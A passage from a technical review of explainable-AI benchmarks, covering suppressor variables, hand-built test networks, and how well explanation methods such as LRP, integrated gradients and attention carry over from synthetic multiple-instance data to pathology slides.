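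In the simplest version, the label $z$ is 1 or −1, the first feature is $x_1 = z + \eta$ and the second is $x_2 = \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise. The second feature is unrelated to the label, yet $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general version, where the two features contain different but correlated Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best possible classifier uses the sign of $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with

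$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

The second weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the weights are 0.44 and 0.90. (The paper prints 0.42 for the first, but its formula gives 0.44.) The second feature carries no information about the label on its own, yet it has about twice the weight of the first because adding it raises the possible accuracy from 84 to 95 percent.

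The table applies the definitions of four importance measures to this example. The measures use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model's weight | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.11 | 0.24 |
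| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 0.59 | 0 |

In a linear model, gradients equal the weights and LIME's scores are approximately proportional to them, so both methods give the result in the first row. The second row is a simple perturbation test. Integrated gradients and SHAP, whether or not it accounts for correlations between features, also assign importance to the suppressor. The covariance in the last row, known as the activation pattern, is zero because the model has removed exactly the part of its output that would have varied with $x_2$.

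### Suppressors in images

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built images of 8 by 8 pixels to measure how much this matters. The class signal occupied two patches on the left. A distractor, which varied independently of the class, overlapped the upper signal patch and filled another patch at the upper right. The answer key contained only the signal pixels. A linear model could use the upper right patch to remove the distractor from the upper left, which makes the upper right pixels suppressors.

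The benchmark used 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of several signal strengths, and scored the methods by how well they separated signal pixels from the others, applying the IAUC calculation to pixels. With the strongest signal, the models classified almost perfectly. The activation pattern and its relatives approached 1, while LIME and two methods based on shuffling features levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and LRP were in between. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the upper right patch, which held only the distractor, more importance than the lower left patch, which held only the signal.

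The activation pattern succeeds partly because of how the benchmark defines the correct answer. The answer key lists the pixels statistically related to the label, and in a linear problem their covariance with the label identifies them. Someone could probably score very well by computing that covariance without training a model. The experiment is better evidence that the popular methods assign importance to suppressors than that the activation pattern explains models.

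*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the test to non-linear problems. Its models classified images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels. In one task each shape had a fixed position, and in another it could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In an XOR task every image contained both shapes. They were both brighter or both darker than the background in one class, and one was brighter and the other darker in the second class. A fourth task multiplied the shape and background together. The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes the noise beside a shape resemble the noise on top of it.

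In tests of 16 explanation methods on up to three types of model, scores were usually lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. In the task with moving shapes on smoothed noise, the convolutional networks classified 100 percent of test images correctly, but a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, located the shapes better than nearly all the explanation methods.

Differences in shape strength partly confound the comparison between backgrounds. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength until the models were accurate enough, and in three of the four tasks the shapes were weaker on smoothed noise than on independent noise. For the multiplied shapes, the strength was 0.64 on independent noise and 0.04 on smoothed noise. The XOR task used 0.1 on both. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that the shapes in the moving task had to be very conspicuous, which helps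 explain the filter's success.

One of the benchmark's scores, importance mass accuracy, allows for models that use only part of a shape. It is the share of the total importance that falls inside the shape, so a heatmap that highlights only a corner of the T can still get a perfect score. However, a heatmap that highlights only one pixel inside the shape can also get a perfect score, and an explanation still scores lower for showing that the model relies on the background.

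### An attempt to remove the suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a three-step method that adapts the activation pattern to single predictions of non-linear models.

1. It fits a linear surrogate to the model around one input, as LIME does. The surrogate's weights may credit suppressors.
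2. It collects training examples and gives more weight to those that are close to the input.
3. It measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across these examples, and uses the result as the feature's score.

In formula, with $\tilde{y}$ for the surrogate's output and $\lambda$ for a constant that stabilises the estimate, the score of feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}.$$

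The PatternLocal paper demonstrates its method on an XOR-like problem with two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a disturbance $d$. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave $x_3$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. The paper also derives a score of exactly zero for the suppressor, but the derivation assumes that nearby examples have the same correlations as the whole dataset. Narrowing the neighbourhood generally changes those correlations, so describing one prediction more closely can make it harder to bring the suppressor's score to zero.

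On *XAI-TRIS*, PatternLocal located the shapes better than all the other methods in the XOR task and in the moving-shape task with independent noise. In the moving-shape task with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues chose PatternLocal's settings by trying 200 combinations for each dataset and comparing the heatmaps with the true shapes on validation images. They tuned LIME in the same way, but several other methods had no settings to tune. A user who doesn't know the true shapes could not tune any of the methods this way.

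A harder test used real brain scans with artificial lesions. Each method was scored by how far its importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, so lower is better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, slightly better than LIME at 0.171 but much worse than integrated gradients at 0.101. About 97 percent of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 89 percent for integrated gradients. PatternLocal had the lowest distance when the researchers counted only regions with importance above 0.9. They argue that this is more realistic because users often look only at the top regions. That is reasonable, but it makes the improvement depend on the chosen threshold.

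### Should an explanation credit a suppressor?

Wilming and two groups of colleagues argue that people who are told a feature is important assume it is related to the outcome. They therefore require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label. If an explanation highlighted sex, a clinician might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. A clinician who knew that sex was unrelated to the disease might instead distrust a model that was using it properly.

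The model does rely on the suppressor, however. In the two-variable example, the suppressor's weight is twice that of the informative feature, and recording it incorrectly makes predictions worse. An engineer checking what could go wrong needs to know this, and an explanation that gave the suppressor a score of zero would hide it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the model may be useful for debugging, but they object to studying it as if each feature could change independently of the others.

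The two sides are answering different questions, so neither answer key is right for every use. Penalising a method for highlighting suppressors makes sense when the goal is to find biological signs of a disease, but not when it is to audit a model. A benchmark that counts every highlighted suppressor as an error should not describe the result as a failure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation may have to highlight suppressors.

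Requiring a statistical association also causes a problem with XOR. In the XOR task of *XAI-TRIS*, each pixel of the T is equally likely to be brightened or darkened in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Under a strict reading of the requirement, both shapes in the image would be unimportant, although together they determine the class. Clark and colleagues also count features linked to the label by construction, which solves the problem but moves the definition back towards the builder's rule.

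The Gaussian bags of Haab and colleagues contain no suppressor instances, because the noise in one instance is independent of the noise in the others. Real samples might contain them. If a laboratory stained one tissue slide more darkly than another, a model could use the healthy tissue to estimate the difference and correct the appearance of the tumour. The healthy patches would then be useful to the model even though they are irrelevant to the diagnosis. A benchmark designer could test this by adding the same random shift to every instance in a bag.

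### Networks with known workings

One way to close the gap between rule and model is to build the model by hand. Zhang and colleagues set every weight of a convolutional network so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. Its basic component checks whether a whole number $x$ exceeds $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big),$$

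where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ gives a detector that responds only to the number 5, and three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise an exact colour. The rest of the network adds up the matching pixels. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, so it is comparable in size to a small trained network.

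The researchers know from the design, without inferring it from accuracy, that every pixel of a counted colour has the same effect on the count, so an explanation that misses those pixels is definitely wrong. Integrated gradients passed the test, which required an F1 score of at least 0.5, when its baseline was the true background colour. It failed when the baseline was black, a common default that differs only slightly from the dark grey background. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it.

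Zhang and colleagues also used the same network to check perturbation tests. They added components that made it respond erratically to colours outside the design, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the explanation methods with perturbation tests and compared these rankings with those from the known answers. With the added components, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for a test that gradually inserts pixels, and from 0.61 to 0.47 for one that deletes them. A perturbation test is therefore not a dependable substitute for known answers if the model responds erratically to the altered inputs.

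*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a software library. Most of its tests for tabular data pair a dataset with a hand-built network that has one specific behaviour, such as two features interacting or one feature cancelling another. The library also trains ordinary networks on the same data, so users can check whether results from the hand-built networks also hold for trained ones. The table shows the mean squared error of the explanation scores.

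| Behaviour and explanation method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting features, integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| AND, integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Cancelling features, integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Cancelling features, sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| OR, gradient × input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

Lee and colleagues expected larger errors on trained networks because these may not follow the intended rule exactly. The first two rows fit that expectation. The AND networks had almost no prediction error, but two networks can agree whenever the inputs are true or false and still differ at the values in between, which integrated gradients also uses. A network can therefore differ from the intended rule without any loss of accuracy.

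The cancelling features and the OR task show that hand-built networks can exaggerate an explanation method's weaknesses. Integrated gradients did worse on the hand-built cancelling network than on the trained one, probably because cancellation in the hand-built network switches off individual hidden units and leaves no gradient. A trained network may spread the same behaviour over many units. For OR, the error of gradient × input was about 50 times larger on the hand-built network than on the trained one. A developer who relied on the hand-built result would reject the method for a weakness that hardly appears after ordinary training.

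Knowing how a network works also doesn't determine how much credit each input deserves. Lee and colleagues derived their expected scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, and another definition could give different scores. Hand-built networks are most convincing as tests for plain errors. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on one of these tests. Lee and colleagues traced this to a difference between the published method and its implementation in Captum, a popular software library. The error fell to zero after they corrected the difference.

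### Checking what a trained MIL model has learned

Another option is to train the model normally and test whether it learned the intended rule before scoring its explanations. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) proposed such tests for the OR rule. Under OR, no instance can count against the positive class. A model can break this rule by calling every bag positive unless it finds an instance typical of negative bags. Raff and Holt's synthetic datasets make this violation easy to learn and include test bags on which it gives the wrong answers. Each of the five prominent neural MIL models they examined failed at least one test.

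These tests are easy to run and don't depend on any explanation method. But each one covers only the violation its author thought of, and a model that passes on one dataset may still take a shortcut on another. The tests also apply only to OR. A model that cannot treat an instance as evidence against the positive class would pass, but it could not learn XOR or the Pos-Neg digit task, where such evidence is part of the rule.

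The averaging solution needs a different test. A builder could train a model on digit bags in which half the images are key, then alter some positive test bags in three steps.

1. Replace all the irrelevant digits with other irrelevant digits. The bag should stay positive.
2. Replace all but one of the key digits with irrelevant ones. Under OR, the bag should still be positive.
3. Replace the last key digit. The bag should become negative.

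A model that compares the average with a cut-off would pass the first and third steps but fail the second. A model that recognises only some of the key digits would do the same if the remaining one is of a kind it misses. The replacements are ordinary MNIST images, so the altered bags differ less from the training data than images with blacked-out regions do, although a bag with only one key digit would still be unusual.

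If a model passes, the hidden labels are a much fairer answer key for it. But the selection uses hidden labels, which a biologist doesn't have, so a benchmark builder should also report scores for the models that failed.

### Designs that leave only one solution

It would be simpler if the data forced every accurate model to focus its attention on the key instances. In the Gaussian OR task, this requires both lowering the witness rate and moving the two populations apart. If only the rate is lowered, to 1 percent, a bag of 250 has two or three key instances, while about six ordinary ones lie beyond the key population's centre by chance, so no model could classify such bags well. With 6 standard deviations between the centres, averaging would classify only about two-thirds of the bags correctly, while checking for any instance more than 4 standard deviations from the ordinary centre would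 classify over 99 percent correctly.

A model with an encoder could still solve this version with equal attention weights. A single ReLU unit can turn every value below 4 into zero and leave larger values positive, so the plain average of its outputs is clearly above zero only if the bag contains a key instance. To rule this out, the builder would have to remove the encoder or restrict it to a linear function, so that only attention can single out the rare instances.

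That would make uniform attention a real failure, because a model with it could not classify the bags. But the benchmark would no longer test an encoder and attention trained together, and it would exclude most models people use, since they rely on encoders to turn images or protein measurements into something a classifier can average.

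## Whether results on constructed data carry over to real tissue

In a single study, Hense and colleagues compared several explanation methods on both digit bags and microscope slides of real tissue, which shows whether the same methods do best on both. Their slides hold about 10,000 patches on average, compared with 30 images in a digit bag, and nobody knows how much evidence each patch carries.

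They therefore relied on their perturbation test, applied to slides the model had classified correctly. The test averages the model's prediction as the highest-ranked patches are removed. A score of 1.00 means the prediction stayed at 1 throughout, so it did not depend on having those patches. If the prediction dropped from 1 to 0 after a tenth of the patches were removed, the score would be about 0.10.

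Removing patches in random order gives scores close to 1 because many patches in a slide contain the same evidence. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, gave a trained transformer only 32 random patches from each lung cancer slide. Its AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.974 for whole slides. With 32 patches chosen by their own selection method, the AUC was 0.954.

### Four slide datasets

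Hense and colleagues used four tasks: finding metastases in lymph nodes (the CAMELYON16 collection), telling two types of lung cancer apart, predicting HPV infection in head and neck tumours, and predicting mutations in the TP53 gene in lung tumours. The table gives the perturbation scores for the transformer model, TransMIL, where lower is better.

| Method | Metastases | Lung cancer type | HPV | TP53 |
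|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| *Bag AUC of the model* | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

LRP scored best on all four tasks, and did so again with the attention model, AttnMIL. It also led in five of the six combinations of task and model on digit bags.

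Attention was close to random on the HPV task with both models (0.94 against 0.97 with AttnMIL). But this task is hard for every method. Only 43 of the 433 slides are HPV-positive, so most of the correctly classified slides must be negative. If the model predicts "negative" by default, removing patches will rarely change the prediction, however good the explanation is. LRP still scored 0.75, so attention's result is poor even allowing for the task's difficulty.

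Integrated gradients is the clearest case of results failing to carry over. With the same type of transformer, it had scored 0.80 on the four-class digit task, where chance was 0.31. On slides, it was barely better than random order for metastases, no better for lung cancer type and HPV, and worse for TP53. Someone who chose it because of the digit results would have got a heatmap of little or no use. It did much better with AttnMIL, scoring 0.38 on TP53 against 0.31 for LRP.

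### A larger benchmark disagrees about integrated gradients

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later tested six methods on ten tasks. They kept the four classification tasks and added two regression and four survival tasks. They also added a third type of model, MambaMIL, which processes the patches as a sequence before attention averages them.

Their score compares two orders of removing patches. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first should keep the prediction high for a long time, and removing the highest-ranked first should lower it quickly. The score is the average prediction under the first order minus the average under the second, so random rankings score about 0 and higher is better. For each slide, they then ranked the six methods and a random baseline from 1 (best) to 7.

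Single had the best average rank (1.8), followed by LRP (2.1) and integrated gradients (2.8). Attention, gradient × input and squared gradients had much worse average ranks, between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was unfaithful in almost all settings and often hardly differed from random scores. The main exception was metastasis detection, where attention and integrated gradients did not differ significantly on AttnMIL or MambaMIL models.

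The ranking of the top methods depended most on the type of model. Single was best with AttnMIL and MambaMIL, and LRP was best with transformers. For an AttnMIL model that predicts a DNA-repair defect in breast cancer, Single had an average rank of 1.5 and LRP had 2.1. For a transformer that predicts survival in kidney cancer, LRP averaged 1.4, while Single and integrated gradients each averaged about 2.3.

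Integrated gradients did much better here than in the earlier study partly because its overall rank of 2.8 is an average over three types of model and six tasks that the earlier study didn't include. On the classification tasks, which the two studies share, it ranked well below Single and LRP, and with transformers it was clearly behind LRP.

The new scoring formula doesn't explain the rest. In the earlier study, the transformer's predicted probability still averaged at least 0.99 on three of the tasks when the patches ranked highest by integrated gradients were removed first. Because a probability can't exceed 1, removing patches in the opposite order could have raised that average by only about 0.01, so the two-sided score would also have been close to zero. Ranking the methods could partly hide such small differences, because a method that scores slightly higher than the others on every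 slide still gets a perfect rank.

The encoder could plausibly explain why the two studies' results differ. The earlier study used patch features from CTransPath, and the later one used two newer models, UNI2 and Virchow2. Both studies used an all-zero baseline for integrated gradients, and how unnatural that input is depends on the encoder. However, the later study's rankings were similar for both of its encoders, which weakens this explanation. The results could also differ because the earlier study left out misclassified slides, or because the transformers may have differed in design. Rerunning the earlier experiment with only the encoder changed would show how much the encoder matters.

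### Slides with known tumour regions

One of these tasks does have patch labels, because the CAMELYON16 slides come with tumour annotations. A slide is positive if it contains any metastasis, so the task follows the OR rule, and the annotated patches can serve as hidden labels. Chraki and colleagues used them to score how well attention finds the supporting instances, on the same scale as for their digit bags, where 100 is a perfect score.

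| Attention from | Four-class digits | Adjacent Pairs digits | Tumour slides | Bag AUC on tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnMIL | 86.8 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 98.7 |
| TransMIL | 81.6 | 81.5 | 28.2 | 99.9 |

The two models' attention is about equally good on digits, but on tumour slides the transformer's attention mostly misses the tumour, even though the transformer classifies the slides almost perfectly. This is probably because a transformer lets patches exchange information before it combines them, so a patch of healthy tissue can end up carrying evidence of a tumour elsewhere on the slide. This can happen on digits too, but a slide has thousands of other patches that can carry the evidence.

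CAR-MIL, the training method that Chraki and colleagues proposed, also helped less on tissue. It had raised the Adjacent Pairs score by almost 9 points, but on the tumour slides one version raised AttnMIL's score only from 93.2 to 94.8 and another lowered it to 91.7. AttnMIL's score had little room to rise, but the transformer's had plenty and still rose only from 28.2 to 32.6.

Hense and colleagues' perturbation test showed no such gap between the two models. On the same slide collection, attention scored 0.65 with AttnMIL and 0.63 with the transformer. The two teams trained separate models with different encoders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a perturbation test can miss a difference that is obvious from the tumour annotations.

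### Measured gene expression as a partial answer key

Tumour outlines mark only where the tumour is. To get a more detailed reference for checking explanations, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points across a tissue section.

1. They took slides from four breast cancer patients, with gene activity measured for each patch.
2. They cut the slides into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches. Each region was a bag, and its label was the summed activity of one gene.
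3. They trained a transformer to predict this sum from the patches' appearance, using three of the slides.
4. On the fourth slide, they correlated each patch's explanation score with its measured gene activity, which the model had never received. They repeated this with each slide held out in turn.

This is close to a constructed benchmark on real tissue, because the label is computed by a known sum to which each patch contributes its measured activity.

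For the gene FASN, scores from LRP, integrated gradients and Single correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the remaining slide, Single and integrated gradients correlated moderately, but LRP failed. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on a third and about 0.15 on the last. Attention did worse than the other three methods for both genes.

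The test covers only four patients and two genes, and the team chose the genes partly because a model could predict them well. A sum also involves no interactions between patches, which suits Single. Some of the low correlations may be due to errors in the model, since its predictions correlated with the regions' labels at only 0.80 and 0.75. Still, the experiment is independent evidence that integrated gradients can work with a transformer on real tissue.

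### Which rankings carried over

| Result on digit bags | On tissue slides |
|---|---|
| LRP beats attention | Holds in both perturbation studies |
| LRP beats Single with both types of model | Holds in the 2024 study; in the 2026 study, only with transformers |
| Integrated gradients works with a transformer | Fails in 2024, holds in 2026 |
| Attention finds supporting instances about equally well with AttnMIL and TransMIL | Fails on the annotated tumour slides |

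The most dependable of these results is that attention performs poorly, although attention from AttnMIL is good at finding tumours. The ranking of the better methods is much less stable. None of these studies included Gaussian vectors or single cells, so they can't show whether rankings from those designs would carry over to real tissue.

In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) explain a model by measuring how closely its behaviour matches logical rules such as AND, OR and NOT. Their method reliably recovered the true rules on synthetic bags, and they then used it on tumour and HPV slides. A rule recovered from an HPV model can't be checked in the same way, because nobody knows the true rule.

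### Why removal tests and hidden labels can disagree

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches doesn't create unnatural inputs, because these models accept bags of any size. The result with 32 random lung patches supports them on size. But removing patches in ranked order also changes what the bag contains. Once all the tumour is removed from a lung slide, the model has to choose between two types of cancer using only healthy tissue, which it never did in training. Metastasis detection is a fairer case, because a lymph node slide without its tumour patches resembles an ordinary negative slide.

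Even there, the model may not follow the labelling rule. Of the CAMELYON16 slides, 60 percent contain no tumour, and under OR they should stay negative whichever patches are removed. If the slides that Hense and colleagues scored had the same mix, and the prediction had stayed at 1 on all the tumour-free ones, no method could have averaged below 0.60. LRP averaged 0.29 with the transformer, so if the mix was the same, the model must have begun to predict tumours in healthy tissue once the most normal-looking patches were removed. A test of faithfulness should reward LRP for exposing this behaviour, but the resulting score does not measure how well LRP locates tumours.

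Removal also changes the weights of the patches that remain. Take an attention model with a linear classifier, and let $s_k = u^\top h_k$ be the evidence in patch $k$, $a_k$ its attention weight and $S = \sum_j a_j s_j$ the bag's score, leaving out the constant. Single ranks patches by $s_k$ and LRP by $a_k s_k$. When patch $k$ goes, the softmax shares its weight among the others, and the score falls by

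$$\frac{a_k\,(s_k - S)}{1 - a_k}.$$

Suppose three patches have evidence of 4, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so that $S = 2.3$. LRP ranks the second patch first because it contributes 1.4 of the 2.3. Removing it raises the score to 3.0, since most of its weight passes to the stronger first patch. Single ranks the first patch first, and removing that patch lowers the score to about 1.9. Single therefore does better on the perturbation test, although the LRP ranking correctly reflects where the score came from. This effect may have helped Single in the 2026 benchmark, but it can't be decisive, because LRP beat Single on all four tasks with AttnMIL in 2024.

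Results also depend on whether the test adds or removes patches. Jung and colleagues added patches to an empty bag in ranked order and counted how many the model needed to reach 90 percent confidence in the correct class. On breast cancer slides, a standard attention model needed only about 1.1 patches on average when its own attention set the order, which makes attention look almost perfect on this test. However, they found that no single ranking was best at all three of adding patches, removing them and preserving accuracy on a selected subset.

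A model can also rely on real evidence that no answer key would list. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used LRP to find the patches that most influenced a transformer's predictions on HPV-positive slides. In one group of slides, all from the tonsil, many of the cells in those patches were inflammatory cells outside the tumour. HPV-related tumours often arise in the tonsil, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection.
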